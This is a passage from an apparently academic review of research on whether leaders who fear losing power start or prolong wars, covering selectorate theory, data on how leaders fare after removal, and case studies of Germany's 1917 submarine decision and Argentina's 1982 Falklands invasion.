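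In the simple version of the theory, a dictator's supporters are loyal from the first day. Valenzuela Correa and Smith assume instead that a new ruler doesn't yet know whom to trust. The ruler gradually finds out, and replaces uncongenial supporters with others from the selectorate. Early on, nobody in the coalition can count on keeping their place, so a promise of future payments is worth little. Supporters who survive the early purges are much safer.

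Under the model's formula, this can be slow. Suppose the ruler in the earlier small-coalition example has a 50% chance in each period of spotting any given supporter they dislike. A supporter's chance of keeping their place for another period is then about 50% at the start, 75% after ten periods and over 98% after fifteen. As that chance rises, private goods win more loyalty and the ruler's margin grows. In a democracy, supporters receive few private goods, so a secure place in the coalition matters little to them and the leader's margin hardly changes.

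New autocrats should therefore be as cautious as democrats and become bolder over time. They should also put less effort into the disputes they start as their time in power grows, because money buys their supporters' loyalty more and more efficiently, and money spent on diplomacy or the army can't go to those supporters. Saddam Hussein is the paper's example of an established autocrat. After a decade in power he invaded Kuwait, and a US-led coalition drove his army out, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. Anthony Eden, by contrast, resigned as British prime minister after the failure at Suez in 1956.

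Valenzuela Correa and Smith use monthly data on leaders in 178 countries between 1840 and 2014 to test the predictions about who starts disputes. New leaders of democracies and autocracies start militarised disputes at similar rates, but the rates then diverge. The main estimates imply that the odds of an autocrat starting a dispute in a given month are about 43% higher after ten years in office than at the beginning, while a democrat's are about 26% lower. For disputes that turn violent, the autocrat's odds are 68% higher and the democrat's 43% lower. The pattern holds when each country is compared only with itself over time.

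The evidence only partly fits the theory. The same estimates imply that an autocrat's odds of starting a dispute peak after about eleven years and then decline, whereas in the model boldness keeps growing as long as the ruler stays. The starting rates are also low, around 1% a month, so even with a large relative change, most established autocrats start no dispute in most years. And rulers who last a decade may be bolder than others who take power, because boldness may help people survive in a dictatorship. Average boldness would then rise with tenure even if no ruler changed. Comparing each country with itself doesn't rule that out, because the comparison still mixes different rulers.

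These results provide little evidence about gambling for resurrection. The model predicts that leaders at high risk of removal are especially likely to start disputes, but Valenzuela Correa and Smith don't test that prediction. They come closest by testing whether democratic leaders start more disputes near elections, and they find no robust effect across 105 countries since 1945. This is consistent with the theory, since desperate leaders would become bolder before an election and secure ones more careful, and the two effects could cancel out. But it is also consistent with leaders never gambling at all. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a measure of each leader's chances of staying in office.

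### Does coalition size explain anything that democracy does not?

The best-known criticism of selectorate theory concerns its statistics. *The Logic of Political Survival* reports that countries with larger coalitions do better on many measures, from literacy to civil liberties, and that *W* predicts these outcomes better than democracy does. But the book builds its measures of *W* and *S* from existing measures of democracy, and *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) puts the correlation between *W* and democracy at about 0.8. Most countries with large coalitions are democracies, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or democracy is responsible for a good result.

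The book tried to separate them by predicting each country's democracy score from *W* and *S*, then controlling only for the part of the score they didn't predict. This attributes to *W* any effect it shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimate for *W* is the same as if the book had left democracy out. When they used the actual values of democracy and of other controls the book had treated in the same way, many results changed. The book had found that government spending rises with coalition size, by 2.3% of GDP between the smallest coalitions and the largest. The corrected estimate is a fall of 4.5%. Of the 70 estimates they checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that living under the largest type of coalition adds 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too large.

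*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), a reply from the theory's developers, accepts the criticism of their method but rejects the conclusion that coalition size (*W*) doesn't predict public and private goods. Its new tests control for the elements of democracy other than *W*. This approach is fair in principle. If needing many supporters is part of what makes a country democratic, controlling for democracy as a whole removes some of the effect that the theory is about. But it works only as well as researchers can measure *W* separately, and a measure built from democracy scores is a poor starting point.

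A smaller detail in Clarke and Stone may matter more for risky policy. In the book's data, *W* and *W*/*S* have a correlation of 0.99, so they are statistically the same variable. The claim that a ruler can survive failure depends heavily on *W*/*S*, because that ratio determines how much a defector risks. A junta that needs 10 of 20 generals and a dictator who needs 1,000 of a million party members both have small coalitions, but the generals have far better odds of a place under the next ruler. The theory therefore predicts that the generals will be less loyal, but these data can't be used to test that prediction. The tests of dispute-proneness have a similar limit, because Valenzuela Correa and Smith treat democracies as having large coalitions and all other countries as having small ones.

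*Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti, 2014) argues that selectorate theory's main predictions depend on a few peculiar modelling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. Without those choices, the theory doesn't clearly predict that democracies will stay at peace with each other or that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. Such leaders may instead provide club goods, which benefit everyone in a group but no one outside it. For example, a leader with 10 million supporters could build hospitals only in the districts where they live, which costs less than building them everywhere.

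Club goods weaken the case that a large coalition makes a leader careful. The war model assumes that victory and defeat affect every citizen alike, so a leader with many supporters cannot shield them from the consequences. If the leader can direct the gains to supporters and the casualties and taxes to others, even a democratic leader may be able to fight a bad war and keep their support. Arena and Nicoletti want to revise the theory but keep its emphasis on coalition size. Size still matters because a leader cannot give each of 10 million supporters as much as each of 1,000, whatever form the benefits take.

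### Which autocrats can their own supporters punish?

Selectorate theory treats a small coalition as a source of safety for the ruler, but a small group of powerful people can also be well placed to remove one. In 1964, the leaders of the Soviet Communist Party dismissed Nikita Khrushchev in a matter of days. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argues that autocracies differ in whether regime insiders can hold the ruler to account, and in what those insiders think of using force. Combining the two gives four types:

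| | Civilian insiders | Military insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the ruler | Machine | Junta |
| Insiders cannot punish the ruler | Boss | Strongman |

In a machine, such as a regime run by a well-organised party, civilian officials can remove a leader who blunders, and they tend to be sceptical of military action. Officers in a junta can also remove the leader but are readier to use force, so accountability to them does less to prevent conflict. In personalist regimes, which are run by bosses or strongmen, the ruler controls appointments and policy instead of a party or the military, and no predictable mechanism restrains that ruler. The route to power in these regimes also tends to favour people who are personally more inclined to use force.

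Using new measures of regime type, Weeks finds that civilian regimes with powerful elites start no more conflicts overall than democracies. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains leaders' behavior mainly by how many supporters they need, because a ruling party's inner circle is tiny compared with a democratic electorate. Selectorate theory can partly explain the behavior of juntas and royal families through *W*/*S*, the ratio of the winning coalition to the selectorate, because their members are few but hard to replace. The ratio is less helpful for a ruling party whose leader can choose supporters from millions of members. In such a party, the insiders' ability to act together against the leader probably matters more than their number, and the theory's simple model omits that ability because it only has supporters compare one job offer with another.

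The distinction also changes which leaders we should expect to gamble. Much like a democratic leader, a party leader whose colleagues can dismiss them has good reason to be careful while safe and a motive to gamble once a failure has turned those colleagues against them. Personalist rulers may be belligerent without facing any threat, so a high rate of conflict among them is not by itself evidence of gambling for resurrection. If they do gamble for resurrection, the threat that prompts it is more likely to be irregular removal, such as a coup, a revolt or an invasion, than a vote by colleagues.

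## Do leaders who fear a harsh fall start or prolong wars?

A leader's fate after losing office depends heavily on how they lose it. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. It records whether each leader lost office irregularly or under the country's own rules, such as through an election or a term limit, and what happened to them within a year.

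| Fate within a year | Regular removal (1,298 leaders) | Irregular removal (473 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 92% | 20% |
| Exile | 5% | 41% |
| Prison or house arrest | 2% | 22% |
| Killed | 0.1% | 18% |

Punishment followed about 8% of regular removals and 80% of irregular ones. Goemans's explanation is that people who seize power by force need to remove the old ruler as a threat, because a deposed leader who stays free at home can rally supporters and return. The one-year limit excludes punishments for things leaders did after leaving office, but it also misses slow prosecutions, so the 8% probably understates how many regularly removed leaders are eventually punished. About half of the punished leaders in the right-hand column went into exile, which can be comfortable or can mean years of hiding.

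Some regimes expose their leaders to irregular removal far more than others. For leaders who took office by the rules and stayed at peace, Goemans estimates the chance of irregular removal within five years at 5% in parliamentary democracies, 14% in autocracies, 23% in mixed regimes (partly democratic, partly autocratic) and 25% in countries changing systems. For leaders who took power irregularly, the estimates range from 8% in parliamentary democracies to 36% in countries changing systems.

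### When backing down is the dangerous choice

Debs and Goemans (2010) derive a theory of war from how much a dispute's outcome affects a leader's tenure and how bad losing office would be for the leader. Leaders concede more readily when the outcome matters less to their tenure and when losing office would harm them less.

An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of losing office and the harm of losing it both matter. A rival demands territory from a country, which would lose 10 by conceding and an average of 16 by fighting. Each leader counts the country's loss in full, then adds the chance of losing office multiplied by the personal harm, which is 20 for a quiet retirement and 100 for prison. A prime minister has a 25% chance of losing office after conceding and a 20% chance after fighting. A general whose officers hate surrender has a 50% chance after conceding and a 35%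 chance after fighting.

| | Total loss from conceding | Total loss from fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister who would retire | 15 | 20 | Concede |
| Prime minister who would go to prison | 35 | 36 | Concede |
| General who would retire | 20 | 23 | Concede |
| General who would go to prison | 60 | 51 | Fight |

A leader fights only when losing office is bad enough and keeping it depends on the outcome. Prison alone doesn't make the prime minister fight, nor does outcome-dependent tenure alone make the general fight. The general fights once losing office is worse than 40, and the prime minister only once it is worse than 120.

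Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts war involvement among types of nondemocracy. They also use it to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. A war's outcome affects democratic leaders' tenure relatively little, and they do relatively well after leaving office, so two democratic leaders have plenty of room to make concessions to each other.

Selectorate theory gives almost the opposite reason, that democratic leaders are careful because they can't stay in office after a defeat. Goemans's data weakly support Debs and Goemans, since defeat in war had no significant effect on the risk of regular removal. But the estimate is so imprecise that it is also consistent with a rise of more than 50% in that risk.

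Comparisons between regime types are weak evidence about whether fear leads to war, because there are only a few types and they differ in many ways besides what happens to fallen leaders. Weeks, for example, explains the belligerence of some autocracies by who surrounds the ruler and how those people view the use of force. A better test would be whether individual leaders start more conflicts when they are in more danger.

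### Does danger make leaders start conflicts?

Chiozza and Goemans tried such a test in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003). They accounted for the possibility that a crisis may itself raise a leader's risk of losing office, as well as the possibility that this risk may lead him or her to start one. Contrary to the theory, leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis.

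This was one of many results that failed to support the idea that leaders fight abroad to save themselves at home. Goemans quotes an earlier scholar's complaint that "so much common sense in theory" had found "so little support in practice". Goemans suggests that researchers had lumped together two dangers that push leaders in different directions.

A leader who expects to lose an election risks a safe retirement by going to war, and even victory may not keep them in office, since voters removed Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush after successful wars. A ruler who expects a coup has much less to lose by going to war, because the coup would probably end in punishment anyway.

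Goemans tests part of this by separately estimating how conflict affects each kind of removal. In the year a leader starts a crisis or a war, the rate of irregular removal is about 65% lower than in peacetime, other things equal. Losing a war multiplies that rate by about eight. A leader who starts a war and loses it within the year therefore faces nearly three times the risk of one who stayed at peace.

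His estimates of the chance of irregular removal within five years, for leaders who had taken power irregularly, show how the bet looks from the ruler's side:

| | Stayed at peace | Started a crisis and won | Started a crisis and lost | Started a war and won | Started a war and lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 8% | 4% | 9% | 4% | 19% |
| Autocracy | 21% | 12% | 24% | 10% | 43% |
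| Mixed regime | 33% | 19% | 37% | 17% | 62% |
| Country in transition | 36% | 21% | 41% | 18% | 66% |

Starting a crisis that stops short of war looks like a gamble for resurrection. Losing one raises an autocrat's risk of irregular removal by about three percentage points and winning one lowers it by about nine, so starting one lowers the risk on average unless the chance of losing is above roughly 77%. The figure is almost the same in the other three rows. Starting a war, however, lowers the risk only if the chance of defeat is below about a third (between 30% and 38%, depending on the row). On these averages, a war with little chance of victory would be a bad bet for the ruler as well as the country.

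Goemans concludes that his results refute the mechanism in Downs and Rocke, which assumes that even defeat leaves the leader no worse off. That seems too strong. The table compares leaders who start wars with leaders who stay at peace, but Downs and Rocke's central case is a leader who is already losing, can no longer have peace on the old terms, and must choose between conceding now and risking a worse defeat later. The estimates also average over leaders in different positions, while the theory concerns the most desperate ones.

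Another problem for the gambling explanation is that a draw protects a ruler about as well as a victory does. An autocrat who starts a crisis and draws has a 13% chance of irregular removal, against 12% for one who wins. Goemans's estimates for victory are also uncertain, and for war he can't distinguish victory's effect on irregular removal from zero. Most of the benefit seems to come from starting the conflict. He suggests that war sends potential plotters to the front, which can help a ruler without an unlikely victory. Idi Amin of Uganda apparently had this aim when he invaded Tanzania in 1978.

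It is also possible that conflict doesn't protect rulers at all. Rulers who start one may have good reason to trust their officers that year, in which case the low rate of coups reflects the army's loyalty.

*Leaders and International Conflict* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) examined how the risk of removal affects leaders' decisions to start conflicts, using more than 80 years of data and a close study of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. A higher risk of forcible removal made leaders more likely to start conflicts, but a higher risk of regular removal did not. If leaders who lose elections can mostly expect a comfortable retirement, this also helps explain why Valenzuela Correa and Smith's 2025 study found no robust rise in disputes near elections.

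The distinction makes the theory fit the evidence, but Chiozza and Goemans drew it after the simpler version had failed. The difference between an 8% and an 80% chance of punishment is a good reason for drawing it, but the result still needs support from evidence they didn't use to develop the distinction. Wars already under way provide some, because a leader who fears punishment for losing should also be slow to stop fighting.

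### Leaders who are responsible for the war

People are likely to blame a leader who took them into a losing war more than one who inherited it. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, uses this difference to identify leaders who have reason to fear defeat. She counts leaders as "culpable" for a war if they were in office when it began, or if they came to power during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A vice-president who takes over from a culpable president of the same party would also be culpable, but an opposition candidate who wins the next election would not.

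*Peace at What Price?* (Croco 2015) reports that leaders responsible for a war are significantly more likely to be punished at home for failing to win it than other leaders who fail. This may be why Goemans found so little connection between defeat and regular removal. If voters punish the leader who started a war and forgive the one who ended it, an average over both will show a weak effect.

Responsible leaders also seem to fight for longer. *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) uses data on wars between states from 1849 to 2003, with one record for each country in each war (271 in all). About 25% of responsible leaders' wars were still going after two years, compared with 15% for other leaders. This comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the wars.

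More puzzlingly, Croco finds that responsible leaders are more likely than others to get a favourable outcome from a war. Gambles for resurrection turn out badly on average, so leaders who often took them should do worse. One explanation is that responsible leaders respond to the threat of punishment by fighting harder, which would improve their chances of winning but is not a gamble.

The comparison may also be unfair. Leaders who aren't responsible for a war nearly always take over in the middle of it, often because it is going badly, so they start from a worse position. Publics that are tired of fighting may choose leaders who promise to stop. That tiredness would then explain both the change of leader and the peace, even if no leader feared punishment.

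Evidence from civil wars fits the gambling theory better. For *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, Prorok (2013) collected data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Wars were less likely to end while leaders responsible for them were in charge, and those leaders were less likely to make concessions. They were also more likely to finish with an extreme result, either a major victory or total defeat.

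The extreme results are the most telling, because a leader who only fought harder would win more and lose less. An increase in both victories and total defeats is what one would expect from the leaders Goemans and Fey describe, who widen the range of possible outcomes because a moderate defeat would cost them office anyway.

Prorok also tested whether the fear is justified, and found that responsible leaders were more likely to be punished after doing badly in a war. In *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, Prorok (2016) stresses that the threat comes from both a leader's own side and the enemy. That makes it harder to remove than in most wars between states. A rebel commander's followers might forgive a poor settlement, but the commander would still have to live under a government with good reason to want revenge.

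Stubbornness could produce the same pattern as gambling. A commander who refuses on principle to share power will also fight until one side collapses, whatever the penalty for losing. People who start rebellions are presumably more committed than those who inherit them. Prorok compared matched cases to reduce such differences, but this helps only with things a researcher can measure, such as the strength of the two sides, and conviction is hard to measure.

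### Can the leader blame someone else?

Quiroz Flores and colleagues doubt that responsible leaders are as trapped as this suggests, because a leader who is losing can sack someone. They argue that the foreign minister is a better scapegoat than a general or an envoy, because most wars end in some kind of bargain and the foreign minister answers for the bargaining even if someone else did the talking. The leader can accept bad terms once the minister has taken the blame for failing to find good ones.

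This would work only if replacing the minister made it easier to end a losing war and the leader were then punished less severely. Quiroz Flores and colleagues test only the first condition. They conclude that leaders don't necessarily have to fight on to avoid punishment, but they have no evidence on what happened to the leaders who stopped fighting.

The evidence linking the replacement of a foreign minister to accepting defeat is shaky because it depends on the statistical method. In monthly data on 84 wars between states, a simple comparison shows no connection. Quiroz Flores and colleagues consider that comparison misleading because the state of the war and the minister's job affect each other. When they estimate the two processes together, they find a large effect.

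The estimated effect is too large to be believable. For a war that has lasted a year under a responsible leader, with everything else at the sample average, the estimates imply that the chance of the war ending in defeat that month is 0.6% if the minister stays and about 62% if the minister leaves. Yet the sample contains roughly 165 changes of minister and only about 40 defeats in total.

The model's estimates reconcile these numbers by implying that ministers almost always leave when unmeasured factors make accepting defeat very unlikely. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured factors that affect ministerial turnover and those that affect accepting defeat is −0.985, where the minimum is −1. A source of turnover unconnected with the war would make this more convincing. The model uses leaders' deaths from natural causes, but there were only eight, and they had no significant effect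 on whether the minister changed.

Another result in the same analysis is more awkward for Croco. Once Quiroz Flores and colleagues control for factors such as the number of countries fighting and the length of the war, responsible leaders are no slower than others to accept defeat. They say they expected this, because a leader who replaces the foreign minister escapes the blame. But the foreign minister changes in only about one month in twenty, so scapegoating can't explain why responsible leaders are no slower in the remaining months. Either the difference in the length of wars is smaller than it appears in the raw figures, or it comes mostly from wars that didn't end in defeat.

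The scapegoat idea may still be right. It makes sense that leaders would try blaming someone else before risking an army, and this probably works better for an elected leader with a cabinet than for a dictator everyone knows is in charge.

### What Pinochet's arrest changed

All these studies compare leaders who were in more danger with leaders who were in less, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A better test would use an event that made losing power more dangerous for some leaders but was unrelated to their own wars. In *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric (2014) proposes the 1998 arrest in Britain of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, which was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes.

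Before then, a ruler who was losing a civil war could usually leave the country. Such wars are hard to settle partly because rebels may promise not to harm a ruler who steps down, but nothing holds them to the promise once they control the police. Exile solved this problem because a ruler living abroad didn't have to rely on the promise. Amin, whose regime killed several hundred thousand people, fled as his enemies approached the capital in 1979 and lived out his life in comfort in Saudi Arabia.

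After 1998, rulers considering exile had to worry that their hosts would hand them over, so staying in office became the best protection against trial for those with a record of atrocities. A ruler who still commands an army is fairly safe from foreign courts, which have no police force of their own. A ruler in exile is not, because the host gains little from sheltering him and gives way to quite mild pressure. Nigeria took in Charles Taylor of Liberia in 2003 and agreed to give him up three years later, after the American president refused to meet Nigeria's president until it did.

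The change should affect only rulers with such a record. Krcmaric identifies them as leaders whose governments deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group in a sustained campaign. (He also calls them "culpable", but uses the word differently from Croco and Prorok.) He compares them with other leaders before and after the arrest.

| | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with a record of mass killing: likelihood of going into exile | About the same as other leaders | About one seventh that of other leaders |
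| Leaders with a record of mass killing: rate at which their civil wars ended | 21% lower, but not statistically significant | 48% lower |

Exile became rarer for the killers but stayed about as common for other leaders, so a general decline in exile can't explain the change. Krcmaric used a statistical procedure to find the biggest break in the killers' rate of exile between 1960 and 2010, without specifying a year in advance, and the break came in 1997. In case the end of the Cold War was the real cause, he also repeated the comparison starting the earlier period in 1989, and again found no difference between the two groups before 1998.

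The evidence on the length of wars is weaker, though it matters more for whether leaders gamble for resurrection. Mass killers' civil wars ended more slowly than other leaders' in both periods. The gap is larger after 1998, but the later sample has only 94 pairs of governments and rebel groups. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that an increase this large would arise by chance almost one time in five, compared with about one in forty for the change in exile. So the evidence that these rulers stopped fleeing is much stronger than the evidence that they fought longer as a result.

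Rulers may also have been reacting to the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which governments agreed in the same year as the arrest. Krcmaric replies that the court didn't begin work until 2002 and can't enforce its warrants. That is a fair reason to doubt that rulers were reacting to the treaty alone. But they may have drawn the same lesson from both events, in which case the arrest had less effect than it seems to have had. This would hardly affect the argument, which depends only on exile having begun to look unsafe at about that time.

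Leaders who ordered massacres after 1998 knew they might one day face trial, so they may have been unusually reckless to begin with. Krcmaric tested for this by modelling the decisions to kill and to flee together, and found no sign that the same unmeasured traits influenced both. With so few exiles to study, the test would probably detect only a strong connection.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a leader's prospects after losing office affect the choice between leaving and fighting on. Amin and the notorious leaders who came after Pinochet faced similar dangers at home, but the value of leaving had changed.

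### Why gambles are hard to detect

Rivals can see when a leader is in trouble, and their reactions distort the record of who starts wars. Suppose that desperate leaders start a war in every dispute, and secure leaders in one dispute out of five. If other governments avoid quarrels with desperate leaders, there might be 20 disputes involving them for every 100 involving secure leaders. Each group would then start 20 wars. A researcher who counted only wars would conclude that desperation makes no difference, although it makes a leader in a dispute five times as likely to start a war.

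In *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, Chiozza and Goemans looked for this kind of caution and found that leaders were less likely to become the target of a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Their 2003 study may therefore have found that insecure leaders start fewer crises partly because rivals avoided provoking those leaders. But rivals can also attack a country because its ruler is weak and its army divided. The data then include an endangered leader who is at war without having chosen it. Recording who started each conflict helps, but governments that want a war often manoeuvre the other side into starting it.

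Leaders at risk of a harsh fall also tend to have traits or circumstances that could lead to war by themselves. Goemans finds that irregular removal is more likely in poor countries, after weak economic growth, and for leaders who took power irregularly. A former coup leader has already shown a willingness to use force and take large personal risks, and so might start more wars than a cautious leader with an equally secure hold on office. Researchers can adjust for income and growth, but they can't observe what a coup leader would have done if fairly elected.

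The theory is also vague about when punishment arrives. In most versions, leaders fight on to delay punishment by their own side. But officers who want to stop a war can remove the leader during it, in which case fighting on brings the danger closer. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, points out that many prominent theories rest on leaders' fear of punishment, yet scholars know very little about how it happens during wars. Sudduth distinguishes coups by members of the ruling coalition, who have access to the regime's decisions, from coups by people outside it. A single measure of a leader's danger would miss this distinction, even though a leader who fears insiders might sue for peace to keep them loyal, while one who fears outsiders might want to keep the army busy.

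Leaders' beliefs are still the hardest thing to observe. A data set can record that a war lasted four years and ended in defeat, but not whether the leader thought in the third year that the chance of victory was 20% or 70%. Minutes, letters and diaries sometimes show this.

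## What do the cases most often cited show?

The most cited cases of gambling for resurrection are a few famous decisions whose makers left letters, minutes or testimony. A clear example should pass four tests. The leaders expected to lose office unless they gambled. They knew the odds were poor, which rules out misjudgement. They rejected a safer option that would have been better for the country, since a gamble with poor odds can be the right choice for a country that has no better option. And they gave weight to their own survival when they chose.

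Leaders rarely write down that they took a risk to stay in power. They usually say, and may well believe, that the nation's existence is at stake. The next best evidence is what they were willing to give up. Rulers who would trade away territory but not their own privileges suggest by that choice that they valued the privileges more.

### Germany, January 1917

On 9 January 1917, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military and political leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including those of neutral countries. Germany had tried this in February 1915 and March 1916 and backed down both times after protests and threats, mainly from the United States. This time it went ahead, and the United States entered the war in April. Germany lost in 1918.

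Goemans and Fey use the decision to illustrate their model, and they trace it to political conflict within Germany. The Socialists had become the largest party in the German parliament, but the landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the empire would not share power with them. These elites hoped to reward workers with the spoils of war instead. Settlers would get conquered land, and payments from defeated enemies would spare Germans the taxes to pay for the fighting. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that an "insufficient peace" would leave workers with nothing but higher taxes, and many thought it would bring down the monarchy.

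By the end of 1916, Germany had little prospect of winning such spoils on land. On the day of the decision, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned that great military strokes would not be enough to win the war. Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg, wrote in his 1919 memoirs that defeat had "seemed inevitable" if the war lasted. By then he had every reason to make the gamble look unavoidable, but an Austro-Hungarian diplomat's report from the time of the decision describes much the same German view, that time favoured the enemy and the war would be hopeless after 1917.

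The leaders also knew that the submarines might bring the United States into the war. Germany's ambassador in Washington repeatedly warned that they would. On 8 January, after a meeting with Ludendorff and the head of the naval staff, Hindenburg noted, "We count upon war with America." Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing bet that staked Germany's future. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, they asked where he expected to be in the autumn without the submarines. By then, they argued, exhaustion would have forced Germany to beg for peace.

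Britain could have tried to prevent the gamble by offering better terms. On 19 December, the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", and by guarantees he mainly meant removing Prussia's military caste. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and knew about the submarine threat. Goemans and Fey argue that British leaders preferred to face the threat because they expected to win and could reward workers with votes, as they did in 1918 with a law that more than doubled the electorate. Germany's leaders, who had ruled out that kind of reward, depended much more on the result of the war.

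It is harder to show that Germany had a better option. Ordinary Germans had much less to fear from a peace without gains than the elite, who expected it to end their rule, but Lloyd George was not offering such a peace. If the real alternative was the exhaustion the admirals described, a German with no privileges to protect might have taken the bet too. Goemans and Fey say that using the submarines widened the range of possible results without improving the average. Their quotations show that German leaders feared both failure and inaction, but they don't establish what average result those leaders expected from using the submarines or from holding back.

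In hindsight, Germany might have done better to wait. The podcast episode *The Cossacks Are Not Coming* (History of the Twentieth Century, 2019) discusses what would have happened if it had waited until revolution broke out in Russia and American banks stopped lending to the British government. The revolution came within weeks of the first sinkings. But no one in Berlin could have counted on that in January, so the timing doesn't show that the leaders knowingly passed up a better option.

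Other explanations don't require a threatened elite. The *1914-1918-online* encyclopedia article "Peace Initiatives" describes a country facing a coalition with superior resources and a naval blockade that was slowly strangling its economy. Its commanders were desperate to break the stalemate. A government could gamble for those reasons without considering its own future.

Some historians see the decision mainly as a surrender of civilian authority to the generals. This fits Bethmann Hollweg, who gave way after years of resistance. A member of parliament wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor would soon be out of office unless he yielded. But he would have lost his job for defying the generals, however the war went, whereas the leader in the model gambles because only a better outcome can save them.

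Misjudgement is another possibility. *On a Knife Edge*, a history of Germany's defeat, calls its chapter on the decision "The Misjudged Stand-off". The navy promised to weaken Britain so much before American help arrived that British politicians would want to negotiate. Ludendorff doubted that submarines could force Britain to submit, but he hoped that a shortage of shipping would make it ready for what he called a sensible peace. The leaders clearly understood how bad failure would be, but it is less clear whether they thought it likely.

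The best evidence that Germany's leaders cared about their own position is their peace terms. At the end of 1916, the government was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though the army objected and this would have made Germany harder to defend. Most of its increased demands were for things it could use to placate the German public. This suggests that domestic peace mattered more to the government than protection against a future attack. However, in April 1917 the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war. This was only a promise, but it suggests that at least some of Germany's leaders were less opposed to sharing power than Goemans and Fey's account requires.

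### Argentina, April 1982

On 2 April 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims as the Malvinas. Britain sent a fleet and retook them by 14 June, and the military junta that had ordered the invasion soon lost power. The usual explanation is that the junta was unpopular and started a fight that the public supported.

Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) gives a careful version of this explanation. The regime had killed as many as 30,000 people in its "dirty war" against the left, and its economic reforms had failed. Hardliners led by General Leopoldo Galtieri took over in December 1981. Political parties were working together to restore civilian rule, and unions were becoming bolder. A success abroad could postpone the return to civilian rule, or help Galtieri win an election after it. The new junta therefore took risks that earlier governments had avoided.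 On 5 January it told the military to plan a bloodless invasion, while demanding that Britain agree to talks that would transfer the islands by the end of the year.

Weisiger points out that the junta gave the order to invade on 26 March and the ships left two days later. This rules out a cruder version of the explanation, in which the junta was reacting to large union protests on 30 March.

Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, doubts even the careful version of the diversionary theory. He chose the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus because the theory should explain them easily, and found surprisingly little support for it in either case. Weak support in easy cases counts against a theory more than weak support in hard ones, although two cases cannot show that leaders never start diversionary wars.

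Others have argued that the junta wasn't in enough danger to need a diversion. *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001) argues that the junta's terror had left people too frightened to act together, so it could rule without being liked. The junta first planned to invade in July, which was slow for a government in danger of falling. It later moved the date to May, and then to April when it suspected that Britain was sending ships to the area. The same regime had taken similar risks when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup, it launched an operation to seize disputed islands from Chile, and only a storm and then the Pope's mediation prevented a war. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses this episode to argue that the junta did not need trouble at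 home to risk a war.

The junta probably didn't think it was taking a long shot, either. Britain kept fewer than 50 marines on the islands and planned to withdraw its only naval ship in the area. Its diplomats had said they would gladly hand over the islands if the islanders agreed. India had seized Goa from Portugal in 1961 and kept it. Weisiger adds that the junta had no military plans beyond the landing and began to bring troops home almost at once. Shortly before the defeat, Galtieri said he had considered a British reaction "scarcely possible and totally improbable".

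The CIA's *Telegram From the Central Intelligence Agency to Multiple Recipients* (1982), sent four days after the Falklands invasion, supports both parts of the usual account. It says the junta acted to counter serious economic and political problems at home, and that Galtieri and the air force commander, Basilio Lami Dozo, were certain Britain would not fight and expected it to back down gracefully. But the information seems to have come from a single source, and the CIA suspected it might be part of an Argentine campaign to influence Washington.

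Schenoni and colleagues reject the idea that the junta miscalculated. They use sworn testimony that Argentina collected just after the war and declassified in 2012. At least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 had warned of a strong British response. On 23 March, military planners listed six possible British responses, from no reaction to a large task force. After the war, none of the three junta members claimed to have expected to beat Britain. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, testified that "we could never win a war against Great Britain".

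This shows that the junta had good information, but it is weaker evidence of what its members believed. Leaders who know they would lose a war may invade anyway because they don't expect one. Lami Dozo's testimony ("How could we even think of a military confrontation?") sounds more like that than a knowing gamble. In *The Year of the Malvinas*, the admiral who planned the landing recalls Anaya's instruction to "take them but not necessarily to keep them", which suggests that the landing was meant to force negotiations. Anaya could also ignore advice. MercoPress (2011) reports that when a friend compared the English to bulldogs that never let go, Anaya ended the meeting. All three junta members also testified after a defeat, to a commission looking for people to blame.

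Schenoni and colleagues explain Argentina's invasion of the Falklands with prospect theory, in which people who feel they are behind take more risks. Argentina fell from the world's 8th largest economy to its 22nd between 1960 and 1980, and its officers had come to see the islands as a piece of the country that foreigners had cut off. A small group of commanders, with few outsiders to challenge them, was then willing to take great risks to get it back. The theory would also explain the 1978 operation, which fear of losing office does not. It does less to explain why this junta acted in 1982 when earlier ones had voted against an invasion, although Galtieri may have accepted the plan in return for the navy's support for his presidency.

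### The second gamble over the Falklands

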